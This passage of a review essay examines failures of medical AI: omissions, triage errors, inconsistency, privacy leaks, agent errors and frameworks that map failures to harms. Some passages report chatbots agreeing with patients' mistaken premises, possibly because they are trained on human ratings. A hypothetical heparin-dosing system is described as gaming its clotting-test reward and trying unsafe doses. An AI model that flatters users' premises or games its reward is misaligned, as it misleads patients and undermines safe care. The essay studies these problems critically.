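Fabrication, which researchers often call "hallucination", is probably the best-known fault of language models. In *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite studies from 2023 that found invented and inaccurate references in ChatGPT's medical writing. A doctor who repeats such a reference gives the patient false grounds for a decision, even if the treatment turns out well.

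In stronger models, misapplied knowledge now seems to be a bigger problem than invented facts. *LiveMedBench* (2026) examined the 100 lowest-scoring answers from each of six models. None of the errors in the GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.5 answers fell into the category that covers hallucination. Among the leading models, 35 to 48% of errors came from neglecting the patient's circumstances, and 22 to 32% from applying a guideline too broadly. For instance, a model might recommend the standard drug to someone whose kidneys cannot clear it. The researchers grouped the errors using descriptions from GPT-4.1, an older model that may have missed some fabrications.

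Omissions can do more damage than false statements. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 cases based on questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields. The researchers compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated how appropriate each action was. Leaving out an appropriate action, or recommending an inappropriate one, counted as a severe error only if all three physicians gave that action the most extreme rating.

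The test covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Harmful recommendations are easier to notice than omissions. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the drug again with precautions. A doctor can see the risky proposal in Gemini's answer and question it. But nothing alerts the doctor when an answer leaves out an essential test because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer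 looks the same as a complete one.

The omission figures may be somewhat too high. The software that marked the answers often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without advice. The percentages measure potential harm, rather than actual injuries, to a patient whose doctor follows the answer exactly.

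A chatbot's answer can mislead a patient even if every sentence in it is true, just as a surgeon's list of risks can mislead if it leaves out stroke. A company that promotes a chatbot for health advice, knowing that it often leaves out urgent warnings, may wrong the people who rely on it, even though the software has no intention to deceive.

*MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) labels the type of failure separately from its severity. Ozkan, a hospital doctor in Istanbul, wrote 44 fictional cases and graded each from 1, for awkward wording, to 5, for unsafe instructions or false reassurance. Separate labels are useful because the same type of failure, such as an invented reference, may be trivial in one answer and fatal in another. The most common type, with 16 of the 44 cases, is failure to send the patient for urgent care. These numbers do not show how often chatbots fail, because Ozkan alone chose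 and graded the cases and the paper reports no model results.

### Agreement and inconsistency

*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tested how easily models accept false claims. Eleven model configurations answered an average of 71.1% of medical questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 38.0% when the questions included misleading information. False statements that resembled formal rules lowered accuracy the most.

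In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether reassurance from friends or family changed the advice given by ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted 13.3% of the time when friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. About half of all shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed reassurance stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable. Reassurance therefore influenced the tool's advice but rarely made it unsafe.

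A chatbot can fail to respect a patient's autonomy by agreeing with her. The woman who asks about her stress headache wants to know what to do about it, and stress is only her guess at the cause. If the chatbot accepts that guess, she loses the chance to make an informed decision. To respect her autonomy, the chatbot must tell her about the possible bleed and then leave the choice to her.

Chatbots can give inconsistent advice about similar cases. In an experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), two people sent chatbots very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The chatbots correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Wu and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in every model they tested. Specialists chose ten changes to each case that should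 not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, but the models' answers got worse.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also gave ChatGPT Health the case of a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The chatbot showed a banner with a link to a suicide helpline in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal blood test results, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

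Doctors are inconsistent too. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians judged how urgently people in written psychiatric cases needed care, and pairs who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Some variation in borderline cases is therefore unavoidable, and a patient who gets the less cautious opinion has not necessarily suffered an injustice. The man with suicidal thoughts has a stronger case for complaint, because normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a helpline number. A company can find such faults cheaply by rewording its test questions.

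### When members of the public ask for advice

Bean and colleagues studied how ordinary people use chatbots for medical advice. They randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

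Given the full scenario without a participant, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with participants, they did so in only 66 to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants themselves named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Participants chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

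Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant began with an incomplete description of the symptoms, and in seven of those the participant supplied more details later. Some participants asked leading questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they got. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. About a third of these were correct, and participants were poor at telling which.

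The participants were not solely to blame. Patients often do not know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask. A chatbot that does not ask for missing facts makes an omission, just as it does when it leaves out a warning. Fact-checking its answer would not reveal this omission, because the advice may be sensible for the incomplete description it was given.

The usual tests would not have revealed this problem. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition while their users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. They also did well on different scenarios than real people did.

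The study's main weakness is that its data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer explanations. They also score higher on tests, but the same kinds of test failed to predict this study's results, so higher scores are not enough to show that the public gets better advice.

### Tests of triage advice

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. They gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also recommended seeing a doctor for 65% of patients who could safely have stayed at home, but it sent none of them to an emergency department.

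All 64 emergency responses came from four cases describing either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. The study shows that the tool can miss emergencies that develop gradually, but not that the tool misses half of all emergencies.

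In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answer. For the four emergency cases, the table gives the share of answers that counted as not urgent enough.

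| | Answer as one of four letters | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Wording like a patient's | 21% | 50% |

In response to the patient-style messages, every prose answer that counted as a miss still recommended same-day care. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. The researchers had to reduce this plan to a single letter. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case required an emergency department.

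The answer format can also distort results in the other direction. When the researchers wrote their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its prose answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. They acknowledge that models may give different advice in different formats, so the study cannot distinguish a change in the advice from a change in how they scored it.

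Conditional advice is reasonable if the patient follows it. Across all the cases, 60% of the prose answers to patient-style messages made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A doctor on the telephone would wait for the patient's reply. The experiment by Bean and colleagues suggests that some people would overlook the "if" in such advice or misjudge whether it applied to them, so a plan that a doctor considers safe may not be safe for every reader.

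Weilnhammer and colleagues found a lower rate of misses for psychiatric emergencies when they tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 cases. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5%, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 15.9%. They reported high confidence in all 23, so a user would have had no warning. Their explanations often mentioned severe deterioration but treated the absence of suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. The test messages contained all the relevant facts and were typically over 500 words long, and few people in a crisis would manage to write that.

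Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers across all levels of urgency, 763 were too cautious, recommending faster care than the case required.

Results for models from late 2026 are scarce. The main ones come from the company Cortico, which runs its own benchmark of 900 cases. In Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, but its lead over Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol was too small to be reliable. Cortico reports that the six best models missed 1.9 to 2.5% of serious cases and raised false alarms in 27 to 29% of benign ones. The older GPT-5.2 missed 2% of serious cases but raised false alarms in 40% of benign ones, so on this benchmark the newer models improved more clearly on false alarms than on misses.

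Suppose 1,000 people, 50 of them seriously ill, consult a model that misses 2% of serious cases and raises a false alarm in 28% of benign ones. It sends 49 of the seriously ill people to a doctor and misses one, but it also sends 266 people who did not need to go. Only about 16% of those it sends are seriously ill. The others lose time and perhaps money, and some may ignore the next warning.

### How much each harm should count

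Combining such errors into one score requires deciding how bad each is. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* deducts seven points for missing a serious case completely and one for a false alarm. Under the threshold formula for biopsies, these penalties imply that anyone with more than a 12.5% chance of serious illness should be sent to a doctor. Someone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm would lower that threshold to about 2%, and might rank the models differently.

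Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights partly because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the models. This stability is useful, but it does not show that one severe harm is as bad as three moderate ones.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) weighs different kinds of harm against each other. One language model, Ministral-14B, answered questions from medical exams and research papers. Five models, including Ministral, then acted as jurors and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm.

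| Kind of harm | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Wrong or invented facts | 0.25 |
| Social | Stereotypes or worse care for some groups | 0.20 |
| Autonomy | Hiding options or uncertainty | 0.15 |
| Psychological | Needless anxiety or false reassurance | 0.15 |
| Economic | Unnecessary tests | 0.10 |
| Privacy | Unsafe sharing of data | 0.10 |
| Epistemic | Promoting pseudoscience | 0.05 |

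For each kind of harm, the system takes the median of the five jurors' scores, so one eccentric juror has little influence. It then multiplies each median by its weight and adds the results:

$$S = \sum_{d=1}^{7} w_d \, s_d$$

Here $s_d$ is the median score for harm $d$ and $w_d$ is its weight. An answer with an informational score of 0.3 and no other harm gets 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. An answer with a privacy score of 0.75 and no other harm also gets 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075. A fairly minor factual fault and a severe breach of privacy therefore get the same total. A patient hiding a pregnancy from a violent partner could reasonably object to this weighting, and no experiment could prove her wrong, because she and the researchers disagree about how much each harm matters.

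Separately, the system labels an answer "Critical" if the median for any harm reaches 0.4, whatever that harm's weight. In the example, only the privacy breach would get the label. Setting the same limit for all seven harms is also an ethical choice. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that the weights rest on expert judgement and recommend a formal survey of clinicians and ethicists. Patients should have a say too, because they bear most of these harms.

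The jury labelled 13.4% of the answers to one set of American exam-style questions as Critical, compared with 2.9% of answers to questions about research papers. No doctor checked the labels, and the researchers concede that one of their worked examples may be a false alarm. The jurors' instructions described scores up to 0.5 as acceptable, so an answer could be labelled Critical for a concern the jurors considered minor. The percentages are therefore not rates of unsafe advice, though the method may be useful for choosing which answers a doctor should read.

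### How errors compound in agents

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, often using other software and a memory of earlier work. A chatbot might tell a patient that her prescription is due for renewal, while an agent could find her record, calculate the dose and send the order to the pharmacy.

Suppose the renewal takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects any mistakes, the chance that all ten are right is:

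$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

An agent that seems reliable at every step would thus make at least one mistake in 40% of renewals, or in 64% if each renewal took 20 steps. Some mistakes, such as a misspelled street name, would injure no one.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If all the mistakes concerned the same 5% of patients, whose records are disorganized, the agent would complete the other 95% of renewals perfectly. An early error can also spoil later steps that work as intended. For example, an agent might read a weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, then correctly calculate a dose for that weight, enter it in the order and copy it into a letter to the family doctor. The patient would get 2.2 times the right dose, and the error would look correct because three documents agree.

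If a check after each step caught and fixed four out of five errors, the error rate per step would fall from 5% to 1%, and the agent would complete about 90% of renewals without a mistake ($0.99^{10}$). Another model could do some of the checking. Wu and colleagues found that advice improved more when another company's model reviewed it than when the model that wrote it did, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. But some combinations of models did not help, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. The researchers tested single answers, so the benefit may differ for long tasks.

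A person could also approve an agent's last step. In 2022 China prohibited automatically generated prescriptions and required an identifiable doctor to take responsibility for each prescription. Requiring approval stops an agent before it can do the most damage, but the protection depends on how carefully the doctor checks.

In a review published in November 2026, Li and colleagues examined 58 sources on the ethical risks of medical agents and related systems, and counted how many sources discussed each of eight themes.

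| Theme | Sources out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Safety, reliability and hallucination | 41 |
| Accountability and liability | 22 |
| Bias and fairness | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 18 |
| Autonomy, consent and trust | 16 |
| Transparency and explainability | 15 |
| Access and equity | 9 |
| Human oversight | 4 |

Li and colleagues say that the counts measure how widely the sources discuss a risk, not how often it occurs or how much damage it does. The counts therefore don't show that unsafe advice is ten times as common, or as serious, as poor oversight. Safety is also a broad theme that covers several faults, while authors who worry about oversight may write about it under accountability.

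There is little evidence on agents. Only 12 of the review's 58 sources covered agents in the strict sense, and 22 were about law, policy or ethics. The search ended in June 2025, so the review leaves out agents from the past year and a half. To find out how often agents harm patients, researchers would have to count tasks, errors and injuries in hospitals that use them.

### Memorised records and agent memory

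A language model can disclose private records that it memorised in training. An agent can also disclose records that it keeps in a separate memory, such as notes from earlier conversations.

Wu and colleagues found that models can easily retain details of particular cases, both from training and from material supplied with a question. To learn what cheating on their test would look like, they trained a small medical model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, on 330 examples from the public part of the test. They also gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the public cases and the recommended answers to consult alongside each question. Both models then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. The experiment does not show that a stranger could extract the retained details. The cases were safe to publish because the researchers had changed details of the real consultations so that nobody could trace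 them to a patient.

A hospital can delete a note from an agent's memory or restrict who can use it, but it cannot easily remove one patient's record from a trained model, because training spreads the information across many numerical weights. The hospital therefore needs to remove identifying details before training. Agents also pass information to outside software tools. An agent booking a blood test might send the laboratory a patient's whole psychiatric history when the laboratory needs only her name and the test. Li and colleagues report concerns about both memory and outside tools, but do not measure how often either exposes patients' data.

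Tests of privacy give very different results. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a study that deliberately tried to make medical models fail and reported privacy breaches at a rate of 86%. In their own test, only one of 2,849 answers received a Critical label for privacy, but this is little reassurance because the test used exam questions, which rarely give a model private information to reveal. The 86% rate comes from deliberate attempts to cause failures, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary use exposes a record.

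Disclosing private information is the clearest example of a failure that can wrong a patient without harming her. If an agent reveals a woman's depression to a relative who already knew and does not mind, she is not harmed, but the hospital has still broken its duty of confidentiality if it could have prevented the leak. If her employer finds out and dismisses her, she is harmed as well. A hospital can also wrong patients in this way before any model produces an answer. Between 2015 and 2017, London's Royal Free hospital trust shared large numbers of patients' records with Google DeepMind, and Britain's data protection regulator found fault with how it did so.

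### Compared with having no advice

Patients who ask a chatbot for help may have nobody else to ask, so Wu and colleagues also scored the option of doing nothing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher share than for any model they tested, so by this measure even the worst model would be better than no advice.

The comparison with doing nothing probably makes the models look better than it would for the general public. Doctors had considered these cases difficult enough to consult a specialist, so doing nothing was an unusually bad option. Most people with a worrying symptom also have options besides asking a chatbot or ignoring it. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, participants who used their normal sources were better at naming a relevant condition than those who used a chatbot, and about as good at deciding what to do.

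The evidence of benefit is stronger for doctors. Wu and colleagues randomly varied which resources 101 American generalists could use on each case, and the doctors wrote better treatment plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone. But they left out many of the model's appropriate suggestions, so they could have gained more. A doctor in a town without specialists may therefore have good reason to consult a model, even though it sometimes omits something important.

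Whether a chatbot's bad advice harms a member of the public depends on what she would have done without it. Suppose a chatbot tells two women with the same sudden headache to take a painkiller and rest. One lives far from any hospital and would have stayed in bed anyway. The other was about to call an ambulance, and the advice delays her treatment by a day. The chatbot has harmed only the second woman. But if the company knew that its product often missed this emergency and could easily have fixed the fault, both women can complain that the company offered them advice it had no good reason to trust.

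## Mappings proposed in the literature

A hospital that uses AI may have to anticipate failures that have little in common technically, such as a chatbot leaving out a warning and a risk score predicting the wrong quantity. Since 2019, several groups of researchers have tried to help by mapping the failures of medical AI to the harms and wrongs that may follow. The mappings differ most in their starting points, which include software faults, stages of development, ethical concerns, expected harms and general principles. The starting point largely determines what a mapping leaves out.

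### Faults in the software

Challen and colleagues wrote mainly for people who manage clinical safety. They listed eleven issues, grouped by how soon they expected each to matter.

| Expected | Issues |
|---|---|
| Short term | Distribution shift, insensitivity to impact, black-box decisions, unsafe failure mode |
| Medium term | Automation complacency, reinforcement of outmoded practice, self-fulfilling predictions |
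| Long term | Negative side effects, reward hacking, unsafe exploration, unscalable oversight |

A system has an unsafe failure mode if it answers even when it lacks enough data or confidence, for instance by reporting a low risk when important test results are missing. A system can also reinforce outmoded practice when medicine changes suddenly. If a regulator withdraws a dangerous drug, a programmer can delete it from a system of written rules, but a model that learned from old prescriptions may keep recommending it, and there are no records yet of what doctors use instead to retrain it on.

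The four long-term issues, along with distribution shift, come from *Concrete problems in AI safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and others about AI in general. Challen and colleagues illustrate the four issues with software that controls a patient's dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and keeps learning as it does so. If its reward depends on a clotting test, the software might learn to give a burst of heparin just before each test, which would make the results look good but leave the patient's clotting uncontrolled the rest of the time (reward hacking). It might also try dangerously large doses to test whether they work (unsafe exploration), delay the patient's other medicines (a negative side effect), or need blood tests inconveniently often (unscalable oversight).

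In 2019 Challen and colleagues called these issues, including unscalable oversight, "merely theoretical" in medicine. Unscalable oversight now arises in practice when hospitals expect radiologists to check every scan that software clears, even though such software does not continue learning while in use. Challen and colleagues also described a hypothetical insulin pump that needed data on everything its user ate. Many automated pumps now in use still rely on users to enter the carbohydrate in each meal.

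It is less clear whether the other three problems already occur in medical AI. Reward hacking occurs only in a looser sense. Developers partly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which may be one reason chatbots accept patients' mistaken premises. Negative side effects already occur if they include the burden that a sepsis model's false alarms place on busy staff. Unsafe exploration still seems remote because it requires software that experiments on patients while treating them.

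The links in this mapping are causal. Challen and colleagues give an example of how each issue could lead to a bad decision, although many of the examples are hypothetical. They also describe how issues can combine. For example, a usually reliable system may confidently report a low risk of cancer for an unfamiliar kind of patient. A busy clinician who has come to trust the system may then stop considering alternatives.

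Zhang and Zhang also start mostly from technical faults, but link these to a loss of trust. They name five factors: data quality, algorithmic bias, opacity, safety and security, and the attribution of responsibility. They chose these by asking whether the technology is reliable and how its use affects people, and they do not report a systematic search of the literature. Their list can include deliberate attacks, which the eleven issues leave out. In one test they cite, adding barely visible noise to a skin image changed the software's diagnosis.

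Trust is an awkward outcome to map failures to, because losing it is bad only if the software was trustworthy. A patient may distrust software that would have helped her, or trust software that injures her. Some of the evidence also has little to do with AI. Zhang and Zhang cite 144 deaths and at least 1,391 harmful incidents involving surgical robots in the United States between 2000 and 2013, but surgeons generally controlled those robots directly.

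### Stages of development

In *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2020) review existing research with a focus on justice between groups. They trace injustice through five stages: selecting a problem, collecting data, defining the outcome, developing the algorithm and managing it after deployment. They claim that ignoring a technical problem at any of these stages can worsen an existing injustice or create a new one.

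The main example is death in childbirth, which is three times as common among Black women in the United States as among White women. Researchers have neglected the subject. Three-quarters of Black women give birth in hospitals that serve mostly Black patients, and data quality may vary between hospitals. A general definition of complications might overlook conditions that particularly affect Black women, such as fibroids. A model may also fail to account for the effects of social bias, and hospitals with many Black patients may then use it. Fixing only the algorithm would leave the other causes in place.

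Problem selection is the most distinctive stage in this mapping because an injustice can arise there without a faulty model. Sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis are inherited diseases of similar severity. Sickle cell disease is more common in Black patients and cystic fibrosis in White patients, and the US National Institutes of Health spends 3.4 times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis. If nobody builds a useful model for sickle cell disease, audits of existing software will not reveal the gap. No software has made these patients worse off, so their complaint is about unfairness rather than harm. The Council of Europe similarly holds that unfair decisions often reflect social inequality rather than a technical cause.

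*Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications* (Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner, 2020) uses similar stages but attaches questions to them. The stages are conception, development, calibration and implementation, with evaluation and oversight running alongside. Most of the ethical considerations come from a literature review, and the paper adds some that earlier writers had neglected.

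At conception, developers should state what the system is for and disclose any conflicts of interest. At calibration, someone has to choose a threshold, and that choice affects everyone who later uses the system. After deployment, hospitals should watch for unintended uses. For example, a patient cleared of diabetic eye disease by software may think she has had a full eye examination, and a hospital might use a mortality-prediction model to cut costs. A list of software faults would probably miss both problems, since the software may be working as its developers intended.

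Char and colleagues also argue that people should not judge a machine's error more severely than an equally likely and equally harmful human error. This is reasonable, but Char's coauthor Abràmoff disclosed that he is the founder and chief executive of Digital Diagnostics, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

Interviews provide some support for including the earliest stage, in which researchers formulate the problem. In *Physicians' and Machine Learning Researchers' Perspectives on Ethical Issues*, 18 of 21 interviewees raised considerations about this stage. The analysis identified 30 topics, seven of which belonged mainly to it.

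### Ethical concerns and expected harms

Morley, Machado and colleagues, in *The Debate on the Ethics of AI in Health Care*, start from ethical concerns. Their review, which appeared in its final form as *The ethics of AI in health care* (2020), covered about 150 papers and adapted an older map of the ethics of algorithms. It has three kinds of concern:

- Epistemic concerns are about evidence that is inconclusive, impossible to inspect or drawn from unsuitable data.
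- Normative concerns are about unfair outcomes and about how AI changes medicine, including what counts as good care.
- Traceability concerns are about the difficulty of finding what caused a harm and who is responsible for it.

The review then considers each kind at six levels: the individual, relationships between people, groups, institutions, the health sector and society.

The researchers illustrate the levels with a digital heart-rate monitor that warns its user about heart disease. Such monitors are less accurate on dark skin, so a man with dark skin may get poor advice, develop heart disease and then be blamed for not looking after himself. If this happens to many people like him, insurers may discriminate against the group. If his doctor relied on the monitor, she or her hospital may face a malpractice claim without knowing whether the device, the code or the training data was at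 fault. Society has to decide who should be liable. A mapping that considered only individuals would leave out the effects on groups, institutions and society.

Morley and colleagues also list 11 considerations for policymakers, such as which tasks to delegate to AI. They link each consideration to between 7 and 14 of the 18 combinations of the three kinds of concern and six levels. This is realistic, since one policy can affect many problems, but so many links give policymakers little help in deciding what to do first.

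The review leaves out privacy, consent and patient safety as topics because they arise with all digital health technology, though it includes misdiagnosis as a consequence of poor evidence. A hospital that relied on this map alone could overlook some of the problems most likely to affect its patients.

In *The Ethics of AI in Health Care*, Morley and Floridi (2024) updated the map but kept the three kinds of concern and the six levels. They argue that existing accountability mechanisms are weak because the whole development process is opaque, and they want the map to help regulators decide what their rules should cover.

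In *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from the harms people expect. They interviewed 36 experts in China, 20 of them clinicians, about the risks of AI in medicine and sorted 536 interview passages into 15 risks in five categories. They then asked 600 physicians in 19 provinces whether they agreed with 21 statements about these risks.

| Category | Risks | Physicians who agreed, by statement |
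|---|---|---|
| Physiological | Diagnostic error, improper treatment | 51.3–52.2% |
| Psychological | Physicians' anxiety about the technology, patients' anxiety | 28.5–56.7% |
| Data and privacy | Poor data security, privacy leaks | 67.3–76.0% |
| Social | Unfairness, effects on jobs, loss of trust, unclear liability, loss of autonomy | 41.0–75.7% |
| Economic and sustainability | Higher costs, wasted resources, pollution, energy use | 38.5–56.0% |

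Physicians most often agreed with the statement that commercial use of patient data infringes patients' rights. Almost as many agreed that misdiagnosis by AI makes accountability unclear. Fewer (54.7%) agreed that flawed algorithms cause bias in health care.

These percentages do not measure how severe the risks are. A physician may agree that stored data could leak and that treatment errors could endanger lives, but think the second far worse. The sample was also not representative. The researchers recruited physicians through hospitals, WeChat groups and colleagues, and 62.5% worked in tertiary hospitals, the highest level. No patients took part, and 44.8% of the physicians had never used AI in their clinical work.

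Physicians with specialised AI training were more concerned about several risks, including unclear liability, than physicians with no training. Training may make people aware of risks, or worried physicians may be more likely to seek training. The study also reports that, after adjustment, physicians with up to 15 years' experience scored 2.7 points higher on diagnostic error than more experienced ones. This is hard to believe, because the scale runs only from 1 to 5 and most of the study's other effects were below half a point.

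The 15 risks also differ in kind. A diagnostic error is a failure that may not harm anyone, a privacy leak can wrong a patient without harming her, and unclear liability is a gap in the rules. The list is therefore more useful as a record of experts' concerns than as an account of how failures lead to harm.

### From principles to technical practice

Guidelines usually start from principles and work towards technical practice. The World Health Organization's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) sets out six principles. AI should protect autonomy, promote well-being and safety, be transparent, keep people accountable, be inclusive and fair, and be responsive and sustainable. Zhang and colleagues consulted these principles when they sorted their interviews. The sixth principle already covers sustainability, although they present including it as an innovation.

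FUTURE-AI, the consensus guideline by Lekadir and colleagues, sets out specific engineering tasks for developers under each of its six principles. For fairness, for example, it recommends that they identify possible sources of bias early, record relevant patient characteristics and test the system for bias. A developer can thus turn the principle of fairness into a measurement, such as the system's miss rate in women.

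A more recent European framework, *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models*, covers data that patients report or digital devices record. It adds transparency and accountability to the four principles of medical ethics.

These guidelines link practices to the principles they help fulfil, which is different from claiming that a particular failure causes a particular harm. However, a system can pass a test without fulfilling the principle behind it. For example, the care-management software that ranked patients by predicted cost would have passed a test of whether it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients.

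### The cost algorithm in four mappings

That software is a good case for comparing the mappings because researchers have established what was wrong with it and which patients lost places.

| Mapping | Where the case fits | What this brings out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challen and colleagues | Closest to reward hacking, because the software pursued a proxy for the real goal | Software can succeed by its own measure and still fail patients | The unequal effect on Black patients |
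| Morley and colleagues | Misguided evidence and unfair outcomes, especially for groups and institutions | A whole group loses out, and hospitals direct resources away from the greatest need | The specific fault, which was the choice of label |
| Chen and colleagues | Outcome definition | The label was wrong, and developers could predict illness instead | The role of doctors, who made most of the enrolment decisions |
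| Zhang and Zhang | Algorithmic bias | Lower spending made Black patients look healthier than they were | The right remedy |

This case fits reward hacking only loosely, because the software did not keep learning from its results. Challen and colleagues' questions for checking a system include whether its labels record a concrete outcome or a clinical opinion. A developer could truthfully answer that a medical bill is a concrete outcome, so a better question is whether the label measures what the hospital cares about, and does so equally well for every group. Challen and colleagues foresaw that software controlling access to services could perpetuate inequality, but treated this as beyond the scope of their article.

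Zhang and Zhang discuss the cost algorithm alongside melanoma software that was trained on too few images of dark skin, and suggest more diverse training data as the remedy for such problems. More diverse data could help the melanoma software but not the cost algorithm, whose fault was in its label. Treating both faults as "algorithmic bias" therefore leads to the wrong remedy for one of them.

Char and colleagues cite the case in their discussion of biased training data. They also ask developers to state the software's purpose at conception, which seems more useful here. A developer who had to state that the software was for finding the sickest patients might have noticed that cost was a poor label for that purpose.

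Chen and colleagues deal with the case best, since they identify both the fault and a remedy that works. However, they had the advantage of hindsight, as they cite the October 2019 study that exposed the algorithm. Challen and colleagues had published their list nine months before that study appeared. A mapping that fits a known fault well may not help anyone find faults that are still unknown.

### Mechanisms, victims and severity

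A mapping is more useful for preventing harm if it shows how a failure leads to harm, who suffers, and which problems are worst, and if it allows for several causes and effects. None of the six mappings below does all of this.

| Mapping | States a mechanism? | Names who is harmed? | Allows many-to-many links? | Ranks severity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challen and colleagues | Yes, with an example for each issue | Mostly patients in general | Partly, since issues can combine | No, only by expected time frame |
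| Morley and colleagues | In some examples | Yes, at six levels | Yes, explicitly | No |
| Char and colleagues | Sometimes | Partly, with attention to subgroups | Yes, across stages | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Usually | Yes, often as specific groups | Yes, across stages | No |
| Zhang and Zhang | For some factors | Patients and doctors | Partly, as when opacity hides bias | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Briefly, in definitions | Patients, doctors and hospitals | No, each risk has one category | No, only by physicians' agreement |

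The mappings that best explain mechanisms are narrow. Challen and colleagues leave out most questions of fairness, while Chen and colleagues concentrate on them and say little about consent. Morley and colleagues include harms to doctors, institutions and society, but often name a harm without explaining how it comes about. A hospital could reasonably use a broad mapping to decide what to look into and a narrower one to investigate it.

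Many-to-many links matter because a harm often has more than one cause. A missed cancer, for example, may result from both a scanner unfamiliar to the AI and a radiologist who trusts the AI too much. If a mapping gives each harm only one cause, a hospital may fix that cause and assume the problem is solved.

The mappings do not rank failures by severity, which is their most serious gap for a hospital that cannot fix everything at once. The survey of Chinese physicians is not a substitute for such a ranking. More of them agreed that stored data might leak (72.8%) than that treatment errors might endanger lives (52.2%), but this does not justify putting data protection ahead of patients' lives. Severity also depends on the system, since a privacy leak may be trivial for one tool and devastating for another. Failure modes and effects analysis therefore ranks the failures of a particular system.

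### When principles conflict

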